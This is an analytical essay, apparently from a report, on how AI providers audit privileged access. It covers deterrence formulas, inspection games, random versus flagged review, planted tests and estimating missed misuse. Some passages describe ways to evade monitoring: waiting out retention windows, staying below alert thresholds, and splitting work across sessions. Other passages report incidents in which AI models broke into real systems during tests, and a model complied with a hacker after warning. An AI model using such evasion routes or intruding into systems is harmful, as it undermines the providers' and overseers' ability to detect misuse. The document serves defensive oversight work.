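The formula assumes that detection removes the gain from misuse. A user who has already copied a database keeps it after being caught, so misuse is worth *b* − *qF* and the condition becomes *q* ≥ *b*/*F*. The thresholds rise to 11 per cent for *F* = 9 and 100 per cent for *F* = 1.

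A firm with a reputation is easy to deter. If a testing firm could earn $20,000 from an illegal break-in but would lose $2 million in contracts, a 1 per cent chance of detection is enough. A thief who paid $100 for a stolen key loses only the key, so the same break-in remains worthwhile until the chance of detection reaches 99.5 per cent, which no audit can achieve. Auditing can still cut a thief's attack short, but the provider shouldn't expect it to deter thieves.

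Vetting raises *F* by making an account harder to replace. Anthropic asks individual applicants for a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and a firm that wants to run a managed service must name the company officer who signs off on it. Someone removed from the programme would need another identity to return. But a tester who is about to leave the firm may have little to lose, even if the firm has a great deal.

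Deterrence depends on the user's own estimate of *q*, so an audit that users haven't heard of doesn't deter them. Audits also can't deter an agent that exceeds its instructions, unless possible sanctions lead its user to set tighter limits.

Reviewers who overlook misuse weaken deterrence too. If they recognise a share *s* of the misuse they read, the provider has to audit a share *b*/((*b* + *F*)*s*) of the work to deter misuse. With *s* = 0.4, the audit rate needed for a user with *F* = 9 rises from 10 to 25 per cent. For a user with *F* = 1 it rises to 125 per cent, so even auditing all the work would not deter that user.

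The chance that a reviewer recognises misuse in an audited case, *s*, may therefore deserve more attention than the number of audits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this argument about yearly data-protection audits. In its example, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time. The chance of finding a given fault is 32 per cent in one audit and 69 per cent over three. Raising the detection rate from 80 to 100 per cent would lift the single-audit chance to 40 per cent, but so would inspecting 10 controls instead of 8, so the better choice depends on cost. An AI provider whose reviewers recognise only 40 per cent of misuse has much more room to improve, for instance by asking for authorisation letters.

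### The inspection game

A provider also adapts to its users, and will be tempted to audit less if it rarely finds misuse. Game theorists call this an inspection game, in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does.

In the simplest version, the provider decides whether to audit a session and the user decides whether to misuse it, neither knowing the other's choice. An audit always catches misuse in time to prevent the damage. The provider loses *a* when it audits a session and *D* when it misses misuse, where *D* is greater than *a*.

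| | Provider audits | Provider does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| User is honest | User 0, provider −*a* | User 0, provider 0 |
| User misuses access | User −*F*, provider −*a* | User *b*, provider −*D* |

No cell of this table is stable. If the provider always audits, the user stays honest, but auditing an honest user wastes money, so the provider stops. The user can then misuse the access safely, which gives the provider a reason to start auditing again.

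The game does have an equilibrium in which both sides act at random. The provider must audit just often enough that the user gains nothing by switching, which happens at *q* = *b*/(*b* + *F*). The user must misuse access just often enough that the provider is equally well off auditing or not. If the user does so with probability *m*, not auditing costs *mD* on average and auditing costs *a*, so

*m* = *a*/*D*

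The misuse rate equals the cost of an audit divided by the cost of missed misuse, so it is 1 per cent if an audit costs $50 and missed misuse costs $5,000. It doesn't depend on the user's gain or penalty. If the gain *b* is 1, raising the penalty from 9 to 19 lets the provider halve its audits from 10 to 5 per cent of sessions, but misuse stays at 1 per cent. Cutting the cost of an audit to $25 halves misuse.

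The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989). Staying at home because it may rain is an ordinary decision, since the weather doesn't respond, whereas speeding when the police may be on patrol is a game against an opponent who does. Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for analysing such a game as if it were an ordinary decision. When a game has no stable pair of fixed choices, changing one player's payoffs changes the other player's behaviour.

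False alarms raise the equilibrium misuse rate. Agarwal and colleagues study the same game with an AI model that may give misleading answers and an automated auditor that checks it, and they include a penalty for wrongly challenging good work. If each audit of an honest customer costs the provider another $50 in goodwill, the misuse rate in the example roughly doubles, to (50 + 50)/(5,000 + 50), or 2 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues also note that players who adjust their behaviour gradually do not generally converge to this equilibrium. A real provider and its users might therefore swing between lax and strict periods without settling at 1 or 2 per cent.

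The claim that penalties don't affect misuse depends on strong assumptions. Both sides must know all the payoffs, care only about average payoffs, and choose at the same moment, and the penalty must not change what the provider gains from an audit. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent* (2016), a working paper on tax evasion, calls the result misleading because the players' payoffs are not independent. That objection applies here too, because a provider that can permanently ban a customer gains more from catching misuse than one that can only send a warning. A harsher penalty may well raise *D* and so lower the misuse rate.

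### Promising to audit

The assumption that both sides choose at the same time matters most, because a provider can announce an audit rate beforehand. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, describes this as leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it.

In the example above, the provider loses an average of $50 a session in the random equilibrium, with $5 spent on audits and $45 lost to missed misuse. If it instead commits to auditing slightly more than 10 per cent of sessions, a rational user with *F* = 9 stays honest, and the provider spends just over $5 a session. Under this commitment, the penalty also affects the provider's spending, and doubling it to about 19 cuts the necessary amount to $2.50.

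A commitment to audit is hard to keep. Once all users are honest, each audit looks wasteful, and a provider under pressure to cut costs could quietly stop auditing. If users suspect that it will, the commitment no longer deters them.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) extends the idea to many people at once, such as applicants for welfare benefits who may misreport their savings. It assumes that the agency publishes its audit probabilities and that the applicants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency. Even then, higher penalties or cheaper audits never make the agency worse off. The agency also gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after seeing the applications, provided that no single applicant is large enough to affect the overall pattern. This last result may not hold for a top tier, where a single bank can account for much of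 the traffic.

### A hospital and its employees

Blocki, Christin and colleagues built a more realistic model in *Audit Mechanisms for Provable Risk Management and Accountable Data Governance* (2012). A hospital plays a repeated game against each employee. In each round, the employee chooses how many patient records to open and how many of those to open improperly. Software ranks the accesses by how suspicious they look, and the hospital decides how many to inspect from the top of the list, within its budget. It also sets a punishment, up to dismissal, but harsh punishments frighten staff, who then work less well. Violations the hospital misses may still come out through a patient or a regulator, which usually harms the hospital more than finding them first.

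The hospital publishes its inspection and punishment levels and keeps an audit trail to prove that it followed them. Employees then do whatever benefits them most, apart from a small chance of acting unpredictably, as when a nurse loses a laptop full of records. The main theorem shows that a rational employee gains nothing by departing from this best response, and that the hospital could gain only a limited amount by departing from its published levels. In one example that limit is $200, while inspecting all 40 of an employee's accesses at the maximum punishment costs $2,100.

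In a more troubling example from the same work, a hospital has $2,500 for inspections that cost $50 each, and an employee opens 40 celebrity records and 400 ordinary ones. If the hospital minimises its own losses, it inspects 26 of the celebrity accesses and none of the ordinary ones, because the remaining $1,200 would pay for only 24 ordinary inspections, too few to deter anybody. If an outside rule requires it to inspect at least 10 per cent of each kind, it can inspect 8 celebrity accesses and 40 ordinary ones, and the ordinary inspections then deter the employee.

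An AI provider has a similar conflict of interest. An attack on a famous bank would embarrass it far more than an attack on a small clinic, so a provider that audited only to protect its business would probably neglect the clinic. A minimum audit rate for every kind of privileged work would correct this, and government audits could help to enforce it. In the model, the hospital inspects more when it loses more from violations that outsiders discover. Raising its losses from all violations equally works less well, because the hospital then gains less by finding them first.

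The model also covers people whom no available punishment can deter. The hospital stops punishing them and, once discovery by outsiders would do it enough harm, inspects them more heavily to limit the damage. A provider should treat stolen accounts in much the same way, but also close them. The model assumes that employees don't collude and that the hospital never discovers a violation in a later round, so it fits a single rogue tester better than a firm whose directors organise the misuse.

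### Why the auditor should be unpredictable

The follow-up, *Audit Games* (2013), by Blocki, Christin and colleagues, simplifies the setting and studies how to compute the best policy. The auditor has several targets but can check only one. It commits to a probability of checking each target and to a punishment level, which again reduces its own payoff. The user sees these numbers and attacks whichever target offers the greatest benefit.

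Suppose a provider can review one of a tester's two projects each week. The tester would gain 10 from undetected misuse in a power-grid project and 5 in a retail project, and would lose 10 if caught in either. If the provider always reviews the power-grid project, the tester misuses the retail one and gains 5. The provider does better by choosing at random, with a 57 per cent chance of reviewing the power-grid project and a 43 per cent chance of reviewing the retail one. The tester then loses about 1.4 on average by misusing either project, so does best by misusing neither.

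The calculation becomes hard when there are more targets and the auditor must also choose a punishment level, because the best punishment and the best audit probabilities depend on each other. Blocki and colleagues' main result is an efficient algorithm that gets as close to the best policy as the auditor wants. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each check only some of the targets, with a different punishment for each target. This version suits a provider that lets only certain reviewers read certain customers' records.

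### Choosing among a hospital's alerts

Hospitals have far too many alerts to investigate. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center open records about 1.8 million times on a working day, setting off more than 30,000 alerts. If auditors always start with the most serious type of alert and continue until time runs out, anyone who knows the order can commit a violation of a type that they never reach.

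Under the proposed policy, auditors check the alert types in a new random order each time, with a cap on the effort spent on each type. The researchers tested it on 28 working days of logs, using seven types of alert, such as an employee opening the record of a neighbour or of someone with the same surname. Together these produced about 420 alerts a day. In the model, a budget of 90 investigations a day deterred every potential violator, while checking the worst alert types first tended to do very poorly.

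Yan and colleagues set the violators' gains and penalties themselves and acknowledge that the numbers are ad hoc, so the threshold of 90 does not show how many audits a hospital or an AI provider needs. Ninety investigations would cover only 0.3 per cent of 30,000 alerts. The failure of auditing the worst alerts first applies more generally, because violators can predict which alerts will be audited. A provider that always reads its highest-scoring flags first has the same weakness, and could reduce it by also reviewing a random sample of lower-scoring flags.

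The idea for another improvement came from a policy the hospital introduced in 2018, which showed staff a warning when they opened a celebrity's record and required them to give a reason. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies when such warnings are worthwhile.

Suppose an auditor can investigate 5 of every 100 alerts, and violators give up only if the risk of investigation is at least 10 per cent. Investigating 5 per cent of alerts at random deters nobody, so 95 per cent of violations succeed. The auditor could instead warn a random half of the users and investigate 10 per cent of their alerts. Violators who see the warning would give up and the others would face no risk, so about half of the violations would succeed. The auditor also needs to reserve some investigations for people who back out and try again.

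The researchers simulated this on 10.75 million accesses and more than 26,000 alerts from 56 working days. When scaring off an honest user carried only a small penalty, adding warnings to the same policy improved the auditor's expected result by 16 per cent with a budget of 30 audits and by 77 per cent with 70. These gains come from a model, not from a measured fall in snooping. Warnings also drive away legitimate users. In the hospital's logs, 18.6 per cent of the people who saw one gave up. At that rate, the example above would have about nine abandoned tasks for every 50 warnings to honest staff.

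A provider could show a similar warning when a user turns on looser safeguards for a request. It would work best in a chat product, because when an agent runs unattended, no user is there to see the warning and reconsider.

### Flagged or random records

A provider has to divide its reviews between flagged records and random ones. Suppose its staff can review 1,000 records a day, and misuse makes up 1 per cent of flagged records and 0.001 per cent of random ones. They find about ten cases a day if they read only flagged records. Switching 100 of those reviews to random records lowers the total to about nine, because the random records add only one case every 1,000 days on average.

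In return, the provider learns something about use that its classifiers don't flag. The table applies the rule of three to a year of 250 working days in which the random reviews find no misuse, assuming that reviewers recognise all the misuse they read.

| Random reviews a day | Finds given up a day | Random records read in a year | 95% upper limit on the misuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 2,500 | 0.12% |
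| 100 | 1 | 25,000 | 0.012% |
| 500 | 5 | 125,000 | 0.0024% |

Even the largest of these samples could not confirm within a year that the misuse rate is as low as 0.001 per cent, but the smaller ones can still show that misuse is not widespread.

The argument for making only a small share of reviews random is that each discovery of misuse may stop an attack, while random reviews mostly mean reading innocent customers' confidential work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether staff at AI laboratories still understand the research their models produce. It recommends making some of these audits random so that managers can follow trends. It calculates that, at an assumed failure rate of 25 per cent, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. It recommends relying more on signs of risk when failures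 are rarer. At a misuse rate of 0.001 per cent, a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one case would take about 460,000 random reviews.

However, random reviews would probably lose less than one find a day, because reviewers who start with the strongest flags would give up only the weakest. If 0.2 per cent of the 100 weakest flags reviewed each day are misuse, dropping them would lose one find every five days. The 1 per cent precision may also decline as users learn what the classifiers look for. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) is about AI agents that might conspire with one another. It recommends adding random audits to triggered ones so that agents can't learn, as people can, to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

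Random reviews deter people who know how to avoid the flags only if the sampling rate is high enough. If customers run a million sessions a day and the provider reads 100 of them at random, such a person has a 0.01 per cent chance of review for a single session. By the deterrence condition, they would be deterred only if they stood to lose at least 9,999 times the gain. Reviewing 15 of the 75 users on a Red Team grant each quarter gives each user a 20 per cent chance of review, which deters anyone who would lose at least four times the gain, if reviewers recognise the misuse.

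The provider should therefore divide its audit effort differently by tier. For ordinary privileged traffic, spending perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of the effort on random checks is enough to look for unexpected misuse, and a larger share would add little deterrence. In the top tiers, where there are few users and each has much to lose, the provider should spend a large part of its effort on full reviews of randomly chosen users.

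### How much of the audit policy to publish

Audits can deter misuse only if users know about them, which is an argument for openness. Blocki and colleagues add the computer security principle that a protective system should work even when everyone knows its design. Openness also helps honest customers decide what to entrust to the model, since they know who might read their data.

The principle works well for random audits. A tester who knows that the provider reviews 20 per cent of users each quarter still doesn't know who will be reviewed next. It works less well for exact thresholds. If a provider announced that it reviews any account with five jailbreak attempts in a day, a careful attacker would stop at four.

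Anthropic discloses that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards searches a rolling window of traffic for signs such as stolen credentials, but, as Help Net Security noted, it doesn't disclose how long the window is. If the window were seven days, an attacker who knew this could wait eight days between steps. Keeping the length secret has limited value, however, because the 30-day retention period is public. An attacker who waits 31 days between steps can assume that the earlier prompts are gone, unless a monitor has stored a score or summary.

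Providers can also publicise enforcement without explaining how to evade it. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes operations that the company disrupted over eight months in seven areas of harm, and says the company passed intelligence to the authorities where appropriate. Such cases can raise a reader's estimate of both *q* and *F*. They also give attackers some idea of why others failed, so providers need to choose carefully which details to publish.

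A provider that audits few sessions has a selfish reason not to disclose its audit rate. Users who believe that someone reads 5 per cent of their sessions would be less cautious if they learned that the figure was 0.1 per cent. OpenAI's terms, for example, mention automated review of a sample of requests but give no rate. Withholding the rate may deter misuse for a while, but it also prevents customers and regulators from noticing when a provider hardly audits.

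As a compromise, the provider could publish a minimum audit rate for each tier, the possible sanctions and the appeals process, while keeping classifier thresholds, time windows and the exact warning signs secret. To make the minimum credible, it could let an independent auditor check its selection records. It could also generate the random numbers for each quarter's selection in advance and give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of them. At the end of the quarter, the auditor could check that the provider reviewed the users those numbers selected and did not skip a valuable customer.

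## How to estimate the misuse that audits miss

A provider can estimate how much misuse its audits miss only if it also searches the records that its classifiers passed as harmless, or tests its monitoring by staging misuse itself. An outsider cannot work out how much was missed from the number of sessions the provider audits.

### Why a count of detected cases is a poor guide

The number of cases a provider detects equals the number that exist multiplied by its recall. If detections rise from 50 one year to 100 the next, misuse may have doubled from 250 cases to 500 while recall stayed at 20 per cent. Or misuse may have stayed at 250 cases while recall doubled to 40 per cent, or halved to 125 while recall rose to 80 per cent.

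Providers publish counts of the misuse they detect. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. The two figures can't be compared, because one network can use many accounts. A single fake-news operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, according to Anthropic's September 2026 report.

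Counts also rise when a provider looks harder. Anthropic recently launched classifiers for work on weapons and high-yield explosives, so it may well ban more weapons developers next year even if their number hasn't grown. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts it hadn't been aware of. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have served harmful purposes too.

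### Sampling the sessions that nobody flagged

The most direct way to estimate missed misuse is to randomly sample the unflagged sessions. The FBI's auditors did this when they sampled searches labelled as not involving Americans.

Suppose customers run 1,000,000 sessions. Classifiers flag 1,000, and reviewers confirm 50 of those as misuse. The reviewers then read 10,000 of the 999,000 unflagged sessions, chosen at random, and find 2 more cases. The estimated number of missed cases is

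999,000 × 2/10,000 ≈ 200

The total is therefore about 250 cases, of which the flags caught 50, so recall is 20 per cent. A provider that looked only at its flags would have had no reason to suspect the other 200.

The estimate is very rough because it depends on only two cases found in the sample. The 95 per cent interval for the average number of cases in samples of this size runs from 0.24 to 7.2. With an average of 0.24, the chance of finding two or more cases is 2.5 per cent, and with an average of 7.2, the chance of finding two or fewer is also 2.5 per cent. Multiplying both averages by 99.9, the ratio of unflagged sessions to sampled ones, gives a range of 24 to 720 missed cases.

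| Unflagged sessions read | Misuse found | Missed cases, best estimate | Missed cases, 95% limits | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | Up to 300 | At least 14% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 200 | 24 to 720 | 6% to 67% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 200 | 120 to 310 | 14% to 29% |

The top row uses the rule of three. A provider that found no misuse in 10,000 unflagged sessions could still be missing six cases for every one it caught, so the result doesn't show perfect recall. The estimate in the bottom row is precise enough to be useful, but at ten minutes a session it would take almost 17,000 hours of reading, ten times as long as the other rows.

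Reading the most suspicious unflagged sessions first finds more misuse but doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 150 of the 200 missed cases are among the 50,000 sessions that scored just below the threshold for a flag. If reviewers read 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the remaining 949,000, they will find about 15 cases in the first group, seven times as many as before, and probably none in the second. But even if they find none in the second group's sample, that group could still contain up to 570 missed cases.

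The method works better in a small tier. If a top tier has 10,000 sessions, of which 100 are flagged and 5 are confirmed as misuse, reviewers might read 2,000 of the other 9,900 and find nothing. They could then conclude, with the same 95 per cent confidence, that at most about 13 cases were missed. Reading the remaining 7,900 would remove the sampling error.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when misuse is rare. If one of the two cases in the original sample turned out to be an authorised test, the estimate would fall from 200 missed cases to 100 and recall would rise to 33 per cent. Someone should therefore check every case found in such a sample with particular care, ideally by asking the customer for proof of authorisation.

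### Planted test cases

A provider can also create misuse itself and count how much of it the monitoring catches. For example, its testers could attack a server the provider owns from an ordinary-looking Red Team account, without telling the reviewers. If they plant 100 such cases and the classifiers flag 80, measured recall is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 71 to 87 per cent.

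Planting test cases takes much less work than searching a million sessions for rare misuse, and the testers know the right answer for each planted case. Planting can also test the reviewers. If 80 per cent of the planted cases reach the reviewers and they recognise only 60 per cent of those, the whole process catches 48 per cent (0.8 × 0.6).

The result applies only to misuse that resembles the tests. For example, in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), a prompt-injection detector caught 86.2 per cent of the original malicious records, 97.0 per cent of the transformed ones, and 99.9 per cent of those labelled synthetic. It missed about one original record in seven but only about one synthetic record in 800. Its overall recall of 94.8 per cent mostly reflected the mix of records.

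Tests can also overstate how much misuse a detector catches if too much of the test traffic is malicious. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compared ways of detecting customers who send a model many queries in order to copy it. In one set of tests, a detector called SEAT caught every attack when all the traffic was malicious, but only 12 per cent when a tenth of it was. When a twentieth was malicious, SEAT caught 8.7 per cent, not far above its false positive rate of 4.7 per cent. The best detector still caught every attack when a tenth of the traffic was malicious, but only 65 per cent when a twentieth was. Someone who misuses privileged access will probably do plenty of approved work as well, so a provider should mix its planted cases with a realistic amount of approved work.

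Real attackers also change their approach when a direct one fails. Anthropic describes an Iranian malware developer who made ten openly malicious requests, nine of which Claude refused. The safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller sessions. This case involved refusals rather than monitoring flags, but a provider that tested its monitoring only with direct requests would likewise overestimate how much misuse it catches.

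A random sample can show whether the planted tests are too easy. If recall were 80 per cent, the 50 confirmed cases in the earlier example would come from a total of about 63, and the classifiers would have missed only about 13. But the random sample implied at least 24 missed cases and recall of at most 67 per cent, which is below the planted tests' interval. The most likely explanation is that real misusers behave differently from the testers.

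### Comparing two detection channels

Capture–recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. A biologist catches, marks and releases some fish, then later counts the marked fish in a second catch. A provider could treat its classifiers as one search and reports from outsiders as the other.

Suppose one channel finds 40 cases of misuse and another finds 30, with 12 cases in common. The second channel found 12 of the first channel's 40, or 30 per cent. If it also finds 30 per cent of all misuse, its 30 cases imply a total of 100. In general, if the channels find *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases and share *m*, then

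estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Together the channels found 58 different cases (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain undetected. Because the channels had only 12 cases in common, the total could plausibly be from about 65 to 130, even if every assumption holds.

The main assumption is that cases found by one channel are no more likely than other cases to be found by the second. This is often false because some cases are easy for any channel to find. Suppose there are 300 cases, but 200 are hidden too well for either channel to detect. If the channels independently find 40 and 30 per cent of the remaining 100, they will again find 40 and 30 cases, with 12 in common. The formula gives an estimate of 100, and the other 200 cannot be inferred from these counts.

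Shared information also makes the estimate too low, because when one channel passes its findings to the other, the overlap grows for reasons unrelated to the amount of misuse. Quick enforcement makes the estimate too high. If a provider bans an account as soon as a classifier flags it, the account's victims may never have anything to report, so the overlap shrinks. Running both searches independently on the same stored records avoids these two problems, but not the problem of easy cases.

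An analyst also has to recognise when two reports describe the same case. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a set of banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were tracking as UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388, respectively. In at least one case, an email address used to register an account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Without such a clue, an analyst could easily count one group as several. If the analyst in the example missed 4 of the 12 matches, the estimated total would rise from 100 to 150.

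### Misuse that no method can count

All of these methods depend on reviewers recognising misuse. Suppose they recognise only half of the misuse in the sessions they read, flagged or not. In the main example, the flagged sessions would then contain 100 cases instead of 50, and the unflagged sessions about 400 instead of 200. The classifiers' recall would still be 20 per cent, but the audit would have confirmed only 50 of 500 cases, or 10 per cent.

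Reviewers may recognise only a small share of the misuse of privileged access. OpenAI found that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone", where the same prompt could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Procurement for weapons programmes is an example. Anthropic describes a Russian buyer who used Claude to request quotes, write tender documents and find suppliers, and each task looked mundane on its own.

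Reading random sessions one at a time also misses projects spread over many sessions. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket, and split the work so that no single session revealed its purpose. A reviewer who drew one of those sessions might well have found no misuse in it. To include such cases in the estimate, the provider should sample users and read each user's full history.

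The estimate also excludes use that the provider never recorded or cannot review. If the million sessions in the example were only 51 per cent of all use, and misuse was equally common in the rest, the estimate would rise from 250 cases to about 490. But misuse may be more common where there are no records. Anthropic says the platform behind the chikungunya grant application used a service with zero data retention (ZDR) specifically to hide content.

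Even an organisation searching its own records can leave some out. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its cyber tests for cases where AI models had broken into real systems, and found the three incidents described earlier. The scan left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. Sampling the original 141,000 transcripts could not have revealed this incident because it was not among them.

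These incidents also show how long a serious case can go unnoticed, although they did not involve customers. According to a congressional letter from Rep. Casar's office, the earliest of the first three incidents went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

### How known cases came to light

Another way to judge a provider's monitoring is to check who discovered the cases that are now public. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists its sources of leads as its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. It does not give the share from each, but some of the published cases include the source.

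| Case | How the provider found it |
|---|---|
| Seven influence operations using Claude | Anthropic's own detection and investigations |
| Influence operation in the Central African Republic | Tip from outside researchers |
| Influence operation in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI |
| Four weapons development projects using Claude | Anthropic's own investigations |
| Chikungunya grant application | Anthropic's biology classifier |
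| Theft of Mexican government data | Apparently a report from a security firm |
| Romance scam run from Cambodia | Not stated |

The Mexican case shows how much a provider's monitoring can miss. A hacker used Claude to find weaknesses in government networks and write programs to exploit them. *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, on the blog Schneier on Security, reports that Claude warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied, and ran thousands of commands on the networks. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts after the Israeli firm Gambit Security presented its findings. The hacker also tried OpenAI's models, which refused, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). OpenAI banned the hacker's accounts and thanked Gambit for getting in touch, but its statement doesn't make clear whether it had noticed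 the hacker before Gambit contacted it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the romance scam, which probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. One of the banned accounts belonged to an API customer. OpenAI explains how the scam worked but not what led it to the accounts. The same report describes fake law firms that preyed on fraud victims. The FBI and at least one impersonated firm publicly warned about that scam, so people outside OpenAI had noticed it too, though OpenAI does not say who noticed first.

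None of the cases in the table is known to have started with a report from a customer, a victim or the police. That is only weak evidence that such reports are rare, because providers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic warns that those in its September report are not typical misuse. The table therefore probably exaggerates the share of all misuse that providers find on their own.

One reported case did involve privileged access. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had reached Claude Mythos Preview. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic confirmed to Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, from TechRadar, adds that the company had no evidence of access beyond that environment. These statements do not establish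 whether the access took place or whether Anthropic knew about it before the journalists did.

A provider could learn much more from outside reports by checking whether its own monitoring had already flagged each case. If it received 20 valid reports in a year and had already flagged 5 of them, its recall for the kinds of misuse that outsiders notice would be about 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 9 to 49 per cent. This check adds almost no work, since the provider has to investigate the reports anyway. It should count only flags raised before each report arrived, because a later flag doesn't show that monitoring would have caught the case without the report.

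### What outsiders would need to know

Providers already publish a good deal about misuse. Anthropic publishes threat reports and half-yearly figures on government requests for data, and OpenAI has published the recall of its GPT-5.6 monitor on a fixed set of test cases. But case studies and ban counts don't measure how much misuse a provider misses, and recall on test cases has the same weakness as any planted test.

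An outsider could use a few figures to judge how well a provider monitors a privileged tier. The values below come from this section's examples.

| Figure | Example | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use that is recorded and open to review | 51% | How much use the estimates leave out |
| Flagged sessions reviewed, and misuse confirmed | 1,000 and 50 | Precision |
| Random unflagged sessions reviewed, and misuse found | 10,000 and 2 | Missed cases and recall |
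| Planted cases flagged, by type of misuse | 80 of 100 | Kinds of misuse the classifiers miss |
| Planted cases that reviewers recognised | 60% | Misuse lost during review |
| Outside reports that monitoring had already flagged | 5 of 20 | Recall for misuse that outsiders notice |

The time between the first misuse and its detection would also be useful, because a provider that eventually finds every attack may still find most of them too late.

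*SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that screens text for harm, is a good model for presenting such figures. It reports recall and the false positive rate with 95 per cent intervals, and repeats the test three times to see how stable the results are. It also calculates what precision would be if 1, 5 or 10 per cent of messages were harmful, using the lowest plausible recall and the highest plausible false positive rate.

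That caution makes a large difference. Suppose a monitor flags 80 of 100 harmful test cases and none of 100 harmless ones. Its precision appears to be 100 per cent, but its recall could be as low as 71 per cent and its false positive rate as high as 3.7 per cent. If 1 per cent of real sessions were misuse, precision could then be as low as 16 per cent, and lower still at the much smaller misuse rates used in the other examples.

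Publishing recall for each technique would show attackers which ones are most likely to go undetected, while overall recall gives them little help. A provider could therefore give the detailed results to an independent auditor and publish only the totals. The auditor should also write some of the planted tests, because a provider that writes them all can raise its score by making them easier.

Incident-reporting laws serve a different purpose. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. A provider can report only the incidents it knows about, so a low number could mean that little went wrong or that the provider missed most of it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks signatories to send the AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards of each of these models. Those reports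 would be a sensible place for the figures in the table, because the office could compare providers without publishing details that help attackers.
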